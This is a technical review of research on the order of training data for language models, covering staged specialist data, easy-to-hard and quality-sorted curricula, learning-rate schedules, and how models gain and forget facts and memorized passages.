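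On this account, late clean data and a falling learning rate both reduce the noise left at the end of training, so a developer who uses one gains less from the other. But the theory covers only cleaner versions of the same kind of data. It fits carefully edited web pages better than mathematics or code, which teach a model something that most web pages don't contain.

Reordering a fixed set of documents by quality gives results in line with the theory. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), pretraining runs that ended on high-scoring documents beat random order, regardless of which documents came first. Runs that ended on low-scoring documents generally did worse. Putting high-scoring documents only at the start made little difference, possibly because it left lower-scoring ones for the end. In fine-tuning, the best order had high-scoring examples at both the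 beginning and the end.

A second reason to add subjects such as mathematics late may be that the model can't make good use of them earlier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* estimates how much different texts contribute at different points in training. Scientific and technical text, and text that was hard to predict, contributed less at first and more later, while literature was prominent early. This supports the practice of adding mathematics and code in later stages, but it doesn't establish that doing so produces a better final model, because a text can contribute little at first and still prepare the model for what follows.

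### When to start and how much to mix in

The switch to specialist data can also come too late. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, a collection of web pages with almost no code. They added specialist data partway through and fine-tuned every model on a target task before measuring the loss.

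For the 1-billion-parameter model, adding code reduced the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics reduced the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding instructions, general questions and answers, or more strictly filtered web pages changed the loss on each of the four target tasks by at most 0.002. These three were added later than the code and mathematics, about two thirds of the way through the run, so the model had less time to learn from them. Still, the results suggest that general quality isn't enough, since the data that helped were unlike the web pages and close to the task that followed.

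In the most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues used models with 70 and 160 million parameters and varied both when code started, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into the run, and its share of the mixture from then on, from 10% to 80%. Starting early with 80% code gave the best result of all, but when code started at 105 billion tokens, 80% was much worse than 10%.

A larger share of code didn't make up for a later start. The loss was lowest with 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, higher with 20% starting at 63 billion, and highest with 30% starting at 84 billion. Over the rest of the run, these settings come to about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code. The model that got code earliest did best even though it got the least.

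Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has a window of plasticity, after which it can no longer adapt to a large change in its data. Their learning rate schedule could also explain the results. The rate followed a cosine curve, and if it fell to zero, it was at about 98% of its peak when code was introduced earliest and 8% when it was introduced latest. A model trained on code only late in the run therefore had little opportunity to learn from it. This would explain why late code helped less, though it doesn't obviously explain why more late code did harm. Repeating the experiment with a learning rate that stays constant until shortly before the end of training would separate the two explanations.

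Switching entirely to specialist data was also worse than mixing. For the 160-million-parameter model, training on 20% code from early on led to a loss of 2.134 on Python, while training on 100% code from 83 billion tokens onwards led to 2.219, even though the second model saw roughly twice as much code. The mixed model also predicted ordinary web text better after fine-tuning, with a loss of 5.079 against 5.369. Both the starting point and the share of code differed between the two models, so it's unclear which was responsible.

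### Whether a skill has to be learned early

If there is a window of plasticity, developers should introduce important skills early rather than at the end. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach to reasoning in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For some models, worked problems in mathematics, code and science made up 20% of the data throughout, while the baseline had none. They then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples.

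The baseline didn't catch up even with twice as much fine-tuning. It averaged 34.01, against 37.33 for the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. The gap widened after reinforcement learning, when the baseline averaged 37.92 and the best-prepared model 56.66. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they scored 12.29 and 45.21, respectively.

Some details weaken the claim that fine-tuning can't make up for missing pretraining data. About three quarters of the gap between the baseline with doubled fine-tuning and the weakest reasoning model came from code. In science the baseline was slightly ahead, at 40.69 against 40.00. The amounts of data were also unequal. The missing pretraining data came to 200 billion tokens. If a fine-tuning example had about 10,000 tokens, which is typical of the best dataset, the doubled fine-tuning used only about half as many.

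The baseline also seems to have lost abilities in post-training. Its MMLU score fell from 61.67 after pretraining to 41.10 after reinforcement learning, while the best-prepared model's score rose from 65.42 to 72.91. The test set-ups differed between the two stages, so the exact changes are uncertain, but part of the final gap may come from damage to the baseline rather than a failure to learn reasoning.

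One of their results does count against judging data by scores taken straight after pretraining. Adding a small set of very good reasoning examples to a large, varied one made almost no difference at first, with average scores of 64.07 and 64.09. After the models were all fine-tuned in the same way, the one that had seen the small set scored 4.25 points higher.

The experiment didn't include any model that saw reasoning data late in pretraining, so it compares pretraining with fine-tuning and doesn't show whether such data help more early or late within pretraining. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the fine-tuning learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixtieth of the pretraining peak, and the fine-tuning data consisted only of reasoning examples.

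Kotha and Liang tested whether late data could help more under better conditions. They had 4 million tokens of target data, about a thousandth of the run, and could repeat them. They could save all the target data for a second stage or use some earlier, and they could mix ordinary web text into the second stage, a form of replay. They scored each plan by data efficiency. A score of 2 means that the standard plan, which saves all the target data for the end and uses no replay, would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

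| Target data | Replay only | Best plan overall | Share of the gain from replay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 | 67% |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 | 46% |

The last column is the ratio of the logarithms, since these gains multiply. For mathematics it is log 1.85 / log 2.49, or 0.67. Code could be held back until the end without loss, provided that it was used alongside web text. For mathematics and instructions, the best plans held back only part of the data and used some from the start. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the target data before, and it no longer helped when three quarters of that data had come earlier.

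Developers normally use replay to protect older abilities, so it is surprising that replaying web text helped a model learn code. Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons. First, the loss jumps during the first steps on new data, and a gentler change may reduce that jump or give the model more time to recover. Second, a model trained only on a small dataset tends to fit the dataset's accidental details, and web text counteracts this.

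Their midtraining results probably have a third cause. Mixing in web text lengthens the second stage, so the target data begin earlier, when the learning rate is higher. Without replay, the target data occupy the last 3% of the run. If three quarters of the second stage is web text, that stage occupies the last 12.5%, and the average learning rate on the target data rises from about 16% of the peak to 60%. This can't be the whole explanation, because replay also helped in fine-tuning experiments where the second stage had its own learning rate schedule.

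Replay also helped a larger model. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy from 32.86% by up to 4.5 points. When they trained the model on Basque text, replay raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 points.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Akter and colleagues studied large amounts of reasoning data and measured performance after all of post-training, while Kotha and Liang studied tiny datasets and measured loss. Both found that it helps to show a model some mathematics before the end. The sharper conflict is over code, which worked best when introduced early in the experiments by Liu and colleagues but could be left until late in those by Kotha and Liang. The learning rate schedule may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used a cosine schedule, and Kotha and Liang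 report that under a cosine schedule they also got worse results from saving target data for the end than from spreading them evenly.

A run that Akter and colleagues left out would help considerably to settle whether reasoning data need to come early. It would hold back all 200 billion tokens of reasoning data until the last 400 billion tokens of pretraining, mix them equally with web text, and keep the learning rate high until close to the end. The model would then go through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the others. If it matched the model that had seen reasoning data throughout, an early start would be unnecessary, and the baseline's failure would be due to the amount of data and the conditions of fine-tuning. If it still fell behind, that would be good evidence that later training can't replace what a model gains from early exposure.

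## Sorting examples from easy to hard or from poor to good

Changing the mixture between stages is a coarse way to order data. A developer can also score every document and sort the whole corpus from easy to hard or from poor to good. Researchers have tried this with neural networks for more than thirty years, but shuffled data have been difficult to beat.

### Starting small

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, gave the classic demonstration of easy-to-hard training in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, many of which contained relative clauses. The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps. It also succeeded on the full language if he limited its memory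 at first and relaxed the limit later. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed the result in 1999, after finding that their networks learned similar grammars at least as well without a simplified start.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one experiment, they trained a language model on passages that contained only the 5,000 most common words, then expanded the vocabulary by 5,000 words at a time until it reached 20,000. This model ended up slightly better than one trained on all 20,000 words throughout.

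In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) tested thousands of orderings on image datasets. They compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order, each with a pool of examples that grew during training. On standard benchmarks, random order did as well as the others or better, but easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the data were noisy. Both conditions apply to language model pretraining, where most documents appear only once and much of the web is badly written, so the image results left open whether ordering helps with text.

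### Scores, pacing and folds

To sort a corpus, a developer needs a score for each document. A difficulty score estimates how hard the text is to read or predict. A quality score estimates how useful the text is for training, and usually comes from a small classifier that compares the document with text already known to be good. The two scores can differ, since a topology textbook and a garbled web page are both hard to read but only the textbook is good training text.

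The simplest curriculum sorts the whole corpus by score. A looser method divides the corpus into N groups of equal size, from easiest to hardest, and draws at random within each group before moving to the next. A pacing function sets how many of the T training tokens come from group i. Linear pacing takes the same number from every group:

tᵢ = T / N

Quadratic pacing takes more from the harder groups:

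tᵢ = T · (i + 1)² / Σ (j + 1)²

With ten groups, quadratic pacing takes 24% of the tokens from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest. Inverse quadratic pacing favours the easy groups in the same way. Only linear pacing gives a model roughly the same overall mix of data as a random draw from the corpus, so any advantage of the other two may come from the choice of text as well as its order.

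Interleaved or "folded" orders go through the range of scores several times. With three folds, twelve documents numbered from lowest to highest score come in the order 1, 4, 7, 10, then 2, 5, 8, 11, then 3, 6, 9, 12. The model returns to low-scoring text twice, which should limit forgetting, and trains on some high-scoring text early.

### Faster progress at a constant learning rate

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of difficulty scores, training more than 200 models. Most had 500 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The team started with 15 difficulty scores and kept six that measured different things. They averaged each model's accuracy across eight tests and recorded how soon it matched the best average reached by a model trained on shuffled text.

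| Score | What it measures | Best result against shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | How repetitive the text is | Same peak in 41.7% fewer steps (interleaved) |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | How varied the vocabulary is | Same peak in 31.7% fewer steps (linear pacing) |
| Number of tokens | Length | Same peak in 29.8% fewer steps (quadratic pacing) |
| Fertility | Tokens per word | 99.5% of the peak in 45.3% fewer steps (linear pacing) |
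| Flesch Reading Ease | Length of words and sentences | 1.6% higher at the end (quadratic pacing) |
| Perplexity | How badly a reference model predicts the text | Early gains, mostly lost later |

Zhang and colleagues put the savings at 18% to 45% of training steps. Strict sorting gave most models a lead for about the first 4 billion tokens, but the lead then shrank or disappeared. Sorting by perplexity did worst late in the run, probably because the text that a reference model predicts worst includes a lot of garbage. The Flesch result is harder to interpret. A high Flesch score means easy text, and the team describes sorting scores in ascending order, so unless it reversed the scale, those models went from hard text to easy. They started behind the baseline and improved steadily to the end, which fits that order.

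An average over these tests is an unreliable measure for such small models, because they can score no better than guessing on some of them. When the team compared two kinds of hardware, a model of this size scored 48.9% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 19.3% and 18.2% on two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. However, Zhang and colleagues trained six of the best settings and the baseline three times each, and the ranges of scores barely overlapped.

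When a sorted run peaks early, it has not yet reached the hardest text, so its lead could come from leaving that text out. To test this, the team shuffled the data that three of the models had used before their peaks and trained new models on it. These did better than the ordinary baseline, so omitting the hardest text explains part of the gain, but they did worse than the models that had trained on the same text in order.

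The largest gain, 3.5%, came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. The team trained a model first on text sorted by lexical diversity and then on another 10 billion shuffled tokens, and compared it with a model trained on shuffled text in both phases. The model that gained 3.5% started the shuffled phase from its best checkpoint, so it skipped the most difficult part of the sorted data. A model that completed the sorted phase, and so trained on the same data as the baseline, finished 2.6% ahead.

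The warmed-up model was still about 3.1% ahead after 100 billion tokens, of which at most a tenth had been in order. With the team's optimizer settings, the first 10 billion tokens had only about 3% of the AdamW weight by then, so recency can't explain the lead. If the result holds up, it would be evidence of path dependence. But the repeated runs did not include the warm-up, and the model had started from the checkpoint that skipped the hardest text.

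### What a falling learning rate does to sorted data

Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ in all these runs. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that this choice matters a great deal. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus. They scored quality with a classifier that favours text resembling model-written instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. They kept every document and changed only the order, which was ascending in quality, descending in quality, or random.

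At a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, sorting documents from worst to best gave a clearly lower validation loss than random order. With the best documents first, the loss rose as training reached worse text. Worst-to-best order lost most of its advantage under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that ended at 10⁻⁵, and it did even worse under a cosine schedule. Under these schedules, the best documents came when the learning rate was so low that each batch barely changed the parameters.

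The team then varied the length of the learning rate decay (the last 37%, 18%, 6% or 0% of training) and, separately, the final learning rate (10⁻⁵, 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻³ or the full peak). Longer decays and decays to lower rates both reduced the advantage of sorting.

The validation loss is somewhat biased in favour of ascending order. The validation set consisted of the 100,000 highest-scoring documents in a held-out part of the corpus, so a sorted run always ends on text that resembles the test. The average scores on eight benchmarks are a fairer comparison:

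| Learning rate schedule | Random order | Ascending quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

Sorting again helped most at a constant learning rate. But it also raised the average under the cosine schedule, where the loss curves suggest it should have done worst. Differences of half a point are probably too small to rank the two decaying schedules, since two shuffles of Olmo 3's midtraining data differed by more than that.

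For checkpoint averaging, Luo and colleagues combined the last six checkpoints with an exponential moving average:

Aᵢ = 0.2 Mᵢ + 0.8 Aᵢ₋₁

Here Mᵢ is the i-th of the six checkpoints, and A₁ = M₁. The team says this favours recent checkpoints, which have trained on better data. But with only six checkpoints, the oldest has a weight of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, while the newest has 0.20. A plain average of the six scored 50.94, almost the same as the moving average, so the weights seem to matter little.

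The best results came from averaging checkpoints and using a moderate decay, with the learning rate falling to about a third of its peak. With sorted data, this scored 1.64 points higher than random order with the usual decay to near zero. Random order did best with an ending rate near zero, so the baseline had a suitable schedule. But the 1.64 points reflect the combined effect of sorting, averaging and milder decay. The team also compared ending rates on the same benchmarks it used to report the gain.

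Another experiment, which looks more like a staged run, better separates the effect of sorting from that of a constant learning rate with averaging. The model trained on 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text, then on 5 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. With both phases shuffled and a normal decay, its average score was 47.49. Switching to a constant rate with averaging raised this to 47.71, and also sorting each phase raised it to 48.69. Most of the gain came from sorting. Sorting only the second phase gave 47.45, so the order within the larger, poorer first phase must have mattered too. Luo and colleagues suggest that placing the worst text first gives the model time to forget it.

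Luo and colleagues also give a simplified model of the conflict. The parameter starts at a distance L from the correct value, at the same point as the worst training example. The best example lies at the correct value, and the others are evenly spaced between the two. A second dimension contains only noise. Shuffled training moves the parameter towards the average example, at L/2, whatever the learning rate schedule. Sorted training moves it towards the correct value, but a decaying learning rate averages over the last stretch of examples. If the decay covers a fixed share of the run, such as the last 10%, some error remains however long the run is. If it covers only about the last M^(2/3) of M examples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/3).

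In this model, bad data pull the parameter in the wrong direction, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' analysis they only add noise. Real web text probably does both. The model also predicts a larger benefit from sorting than the experiments showed. With decay over the last 10% of sorted data, the parameter ends within 0.1L of the correct value, so its squared error along the main dimension is at least 25 times smaller than under shuffling. In the real runs with that kind of schedule, sorting had almost no advantage.

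### Folded orders and results that disagree

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* reports that ordered data beat random order even under a cosine schedule. In small runs with 160 million parameters and one billion tokens, random order averaged 37.09 on eight tests, simple sorting 37.61, and sorting in two folds 38.19. Using 20 or 100 folds did no better than random order, which the data increasingly resembles as folds are added.

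Folding helped in these runs because the model trained on sorted data without folds forgot what it had learned early on. Its perplexity on the lowest-scoring tenth of the data fell early in training, then rose again once it had moved on to high-scoring text. With three folds, perplexity did not rise again, but each fold began with a sudden drop in data quality, which caused a spike in the size of the gradients. Reversing every second fold removed this drop, and the average with two folds rose slightly to 38.29. Shuffling documents within small windows of the sorted order also helped, because neighbouring documents in a sorted corpus are too alike.

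These small runs had an unusually long warmup. In a run of one billion tokens, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 of about 3,800 steps. The lowest-scoring documents in a sorted run therefore came while the rate was low, which may have made sorting look more effective than it is.

The larger runs, on 50 billion tokens, don't have this problem, because the researchers took the settings from the small runs and did not choose them to fit the larger runs' scores. They tested two orders that rise overall but fold back around certain points. With 1.7 billion parameters and text from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, random order averaged 47.72 and the better folded order averaged 50.11.

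Luo and colleagues also tried folding. With three folds and a cosine schedule, the loss was lower than with simple sorting but higher than with random order. With a constant learning rate, simple sorting did best. How far the learning rate decayed may explain part of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, it fell to a tenth of its peak and averaged about 11% of the peak over the last tenth of training. Luo and colleagues lowered it to a three-hundredth of its peak, so it averaged about 1% over the same period. The two studies also used different scores and corpora, and nobody has repeated one study's folds with the other's schedule.

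The best direction isn't settled for fine-tuning either. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, post-trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using five measures of difficulty. Whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order worked better depended on the model and the task. A fixed difficulty score doesn't reflect what the model can already do, which is a disadvantage with a pretrained model that finds many "hard" problems easy.

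### Longer runs and the same learning phases

A lead after 10 or 30 billion tokens may disappear with more training. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, the length of the original runs. They sorted the same 2,048-token sequences by each of three linguistic scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and how many different verbs the text contains. They compared all three with random order in models of 14 to 410 million parameters. At one billion parameters, their budget allowed only random order and verb variety.

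To see whether order changed the course of learning, they measured 14 properties of the parameters at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states and estimates how training moves between them. With five states, training went through the same sequence of phases in all four orders, and only the time spent in each phase differed. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one phase, and sorting by either of the other two scores lengthened the next.

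This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the states only on the 14-million-parameter runs, and to all the orders together. Properties such as the size of the parameters also depend heavily on the number of steps and the learning rate, which were the same in every run, so two models could go through the same five phases while learning quite different things.

Order had clearer effects on the stability of the smallest models. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale:

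B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients around it, so a high value means that the gradient from a single batch is a poor estimate of the average. Random order gave noisier gradients than the sorted orders in models with 14 to 70 million parameters. In models with up to 160 million parameters, it also led the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to deteriorate late in training. A few directions came to dominate that layer, and the loss began to rise. This did not happen in the sorted runs, and it hardly appeared in shorter runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens.

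The gaps narrowed at 410 million parameters and were also small at one billion. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting mainly protects models too small for their training data. The folded orders in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* did not lose their lead this way, but those runs used a sixth as many tokens and sorted by educational quality.

Sorting improved some abilities and worsened others, by amounts that an average over many tests could hide. On tests of English grammar, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 points on average, though not in models with 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

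Elgaar and Amiri also trained one small model with the verb-variety order reversed, which removed most of the gain in accuracy. The output layer, which had benefited from the original order, still ended in much better condition than under random order.

It is unclear, though, what the model benefited from, because sorting the Pile, the collection on which Pythia models train, by a linguistic score also sorts its very different sources. The word-frequency order put much of the program code from GitHub early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages late. The high end of all three scores included keyword lists, and the low end contained a lot of code and structured data. Even the curriculum based on the age at which people learn words therefore began with text that children don't read. It still ran roughly from easy to hard for the model, because code is repetitive and easy to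 predict.

Elgaar and Amiri therefore warn that their experiments can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from the effect of changing sources. The same caution applies to any sorted web corpus, since quality classifiers also prefer some subjects and formats. A sorted run is in effect a staged run with many small stages whose data mixtures nobody chose. Sorting within each source and drawing from the sources in fixed proportions would isolate the effect of difficulty.

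### The order in which models learn anyway

Even without a curriculum, language models learn some things before others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 91 small tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into upper case. The team tested checkpoints of ten models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and noted when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task.

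The order was similar across models. Copying came first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. Two models from the same developer, one trained mainly on ordinary text and the other with an emphasis on code, had a correlation of 0.87.

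Combined tasks usually emerged no earlier than either of their components, as happened in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task emerged before one component, and in three before both. The model's internal activity also reflected this structure. Liu and colleagues used the tasks that a model represented in similar ways to predict, fairly well, how its accuracy on a new combined task would rise during training.

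The agreement depends on how one defines learning a task. The correlations fell substantially when the team counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. Liu and colleagues argue that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach most of a very low best score almost immediately. With the fixed threshold, however, all the tasks that a model never learned tie for last place, and if the models fail on the same hard tasks, this alone raises the correlation.

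Liu and colleagues call this pattern an implicit curriculum, and it may explain why random order is so hard to beat. A shuffled batch contains both easy and hard text, and the model learns what it is ready to learn. Early in training, the gradient mostly improves copying and the prediction of common words, whatever else is in the batch. An easy-to-hard curriculum therefore presents material in roughly the order the model would have learned it from the mixture anyway.

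Sorting can still save time, because a hard document is partly wasted on a model that can't yet use it. This fits the early leads that Zhang and colleagues found. The saving should shrink in longer runs, since a large corpus has plenty of other hard documents for the model to learn from later. A model given advanced mathematics at the start of training would probably learn little from it and need more of it later, rather than learn it first.

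Imposed order may still matter. Liu and colleagues observed existing models without changing their data order, so the sequence the models shared may partly reflect what is common in web text. Copying and plurals appear on almost every page, unlike multistep arithmetic. A corpus that withheld ordinary prose until halfway through might produce a different sequence.

Dispositions are also less likely than skills to have a natural order. A model has to be able to extract a number before it can do arithmetic with it, but it can learn to be frank without first learning to be evasive. When the corpus supports several ways of responding, no prerequisite determines which one the model adopts. Sorting by quality could affect which one it adopts, as blocked training did with the two conventions that Chen and colleagues tested. If a classifier scores clear explanations highly, sorting by its scores also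 puts text with a particular tone at the end of training. The pretraining studies of sorted data all measured loss, benchmark accuracy or stability, and none tested whether sorting changed the model's conduct.

Researchers could combine two of these studies to test how much the order of the data changes the order in which models learn skills. They would train models of 410 million and one billion parameters on sorted, reversed and shuffled text, with fixed shares from each source, and run the 91 tasks on every checkpoint. If skills appeared in the same sequence in all three conditions, a curriculum could change only the speed of learning. If the sequence changed with the data order, developers would have much more control over when models learn each skill than the implicit curriculum suggests.

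## What a model keeps from early and from late training

Re-evaluation curves show which parts of a run a model retains best, but an average loss doesn't show which facts or passages the model has kept. Researchers study this by inserting invented facts or marked passages at known points in training and testing the model on them later. In most of these experiments, models recall recent material best. Other experiments suggest that learning a skill early can make it harder to remove, or that early training can make later learning harder.

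Time alone doesn't make a network forget. Forgetting happens when training on new text moves parameters that the old text relied on. If g_A is the gradient of the loss on an old passage and g_B the gradient on a new batch, a plain gradient step on the new batch changes the loss on the old passage by about

−η g_A · g_B

Training on a new batch lowers the loss on an old passage if their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Once the model fits the old passage closely, the passage's gradient, g_A, is almost zero, and nearly any weight change that affects the model's predictions on the passage raises its loss. Shuffling limits this increase because related text keeps appearing.

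*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) argues that scores on benchmark tasks don't reflect the loss of facts during pretraining. It notes that large models are known to be weak on facts about particular entities, such as people and places.

### How a fact is gained and lost

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts step by step through pretraining. They resumed OLMo's normal pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, into some batches. A passage appeared once, ten times at intervals of 100 steps, or in ten paraphrases at the same intervals.

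Each exposure raised the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the probability then sank again. A model therefore learns a fact through many small gains, each of which it partly loses. If R(t) is the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, the loss followed the rule

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

so the model lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant a measures how fast it forgets.

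Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains usually faded faster. After 2,000 steps the two were at similar levels. For word-for-word recall at the middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 with repeats and 0.21 with paraphrases. At the latest checkpoint, the advantage of paraphrases was smaller for word-for-word recall and had disappeared on questions that reworded the fact or combined several sentences.

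Chang and colleagues found that late checkpoints gained about as much from each exposure to a passage as early ones. The latest checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly, but only because its learning rate was lower. The difference vanished when they trained all the checkpoints at the same constant rate.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, add that a model needs some preparation before it can learn facts about individuals. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested them on biographies with new wording. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. They then stopped improving for a while, and learned who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in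 the data.

During the plateau, the models were building the attention circuits that connect a name to the facts stored about it. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Making some people appear far more often than others also shortened the plateau, and changing these frequencies during training worked best. This is one of the rare cases in which a curriculum clearly helped.

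The OLMo checkpoints had probably passed any such plateau long before Chang and colleagues inserted their facts, which would explain why later checkpoints learned no faster. The model may keep the circuits for recalling facts that it formed in its earliest training, even if it loses many of the facts it learned then.

Learned facts are much more easily damaged when new ones arrive in a block. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about earlier ones. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen.

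### Repetition and spacing

If what a model gains from seeing a fact fades completely before it sees the fact again, repetition can't build on that gain. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. In a shuffled run of T steps, a fact that appears in n documents comes up about every T/n steps, so the interval for a rare fact may stay above the threshold however long training lasts.

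A simplified calculation shows how much spacing can matter. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit, that gains add up, and that each fades according to

R(t) = 1 − log t / log 10,000

so that half remains after 100 steps and nothing after 10,000. Ten exposures 10,000 steps apart never amount to more than one unit. Ten exposures 100 steps apart amount to about 4.1 units just after the last one, but this falls to 2.1 after another 1,000 steps and to nothing after 10,000. Real gains don't add so neatly, since Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure had the largest effect.

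A stage with its own data therefore helps recall in two ways if it comes last. It puts the exposures close together, and little training follows in which the model could forget the data. The same stage placed early would have only the first advantage.

Batch size also changes the threshold. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot faster. The estimated threshold, counted in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

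### Passages memorized word for word

Developers often want a model to forget some of its training data, such as private addresses or the answers to a benchmark. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models built to measure this. One model in each pair trained on an ordinary web corpus, and the other on the same corpus with inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how often, up to 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens.

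Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted text less well than models trained on 100 billion, although both saw the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues describe this as dilution. A learnability threshold would also predict this result, because the copies in the longer run are on average five times as far apart.

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with one billion parameters and put the insertions in different phases of the run. A model that saw the text only in the first quarter of training had not memorized it by the end, whereas one that saw it in the last quarter memorized it more strongly. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to place sensitive data early. The usual advice to place valuable data late relies on the same effect.

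This need not contradict the finding that passages Pythia can recite are spread evenly through its training. Recitable passages often occur many times in a web corpus, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the text. Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched their insertions, so they knew where every copy was.

### Whether a model can tell when it learned something

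A model might keep a trace of when it learned a fact as well as the fact itself. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) assumed that standard models cannot tell new data from old, and used this to explain why fine-tuning on new text alone erases older knowledge. It proposed giving the model the date of each text during pretraining.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that a model can keep such a trace without any dates. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias so the model couldn't use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each group in turn, with five passes over each.

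They then gave the model new questions about the aliases and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, where they lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, and it also worked on people who weren't in its training data. Adjacent groups were harder to tell apart.

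The model could also learn to report this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trace mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier group, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Longer training on a group also moved its average in that direction, so the trace doesn't depend on recency alone. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence explained only a small part of the trace. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

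These conditions are very different from shuffled pretraining. Each person appeared in only one block, and the learning rate stayed constant, with no weight decay. In a shuffled corpus, most people and subjects come up throughout the run, so the model doesn't learn about them at any single time. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the groups from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

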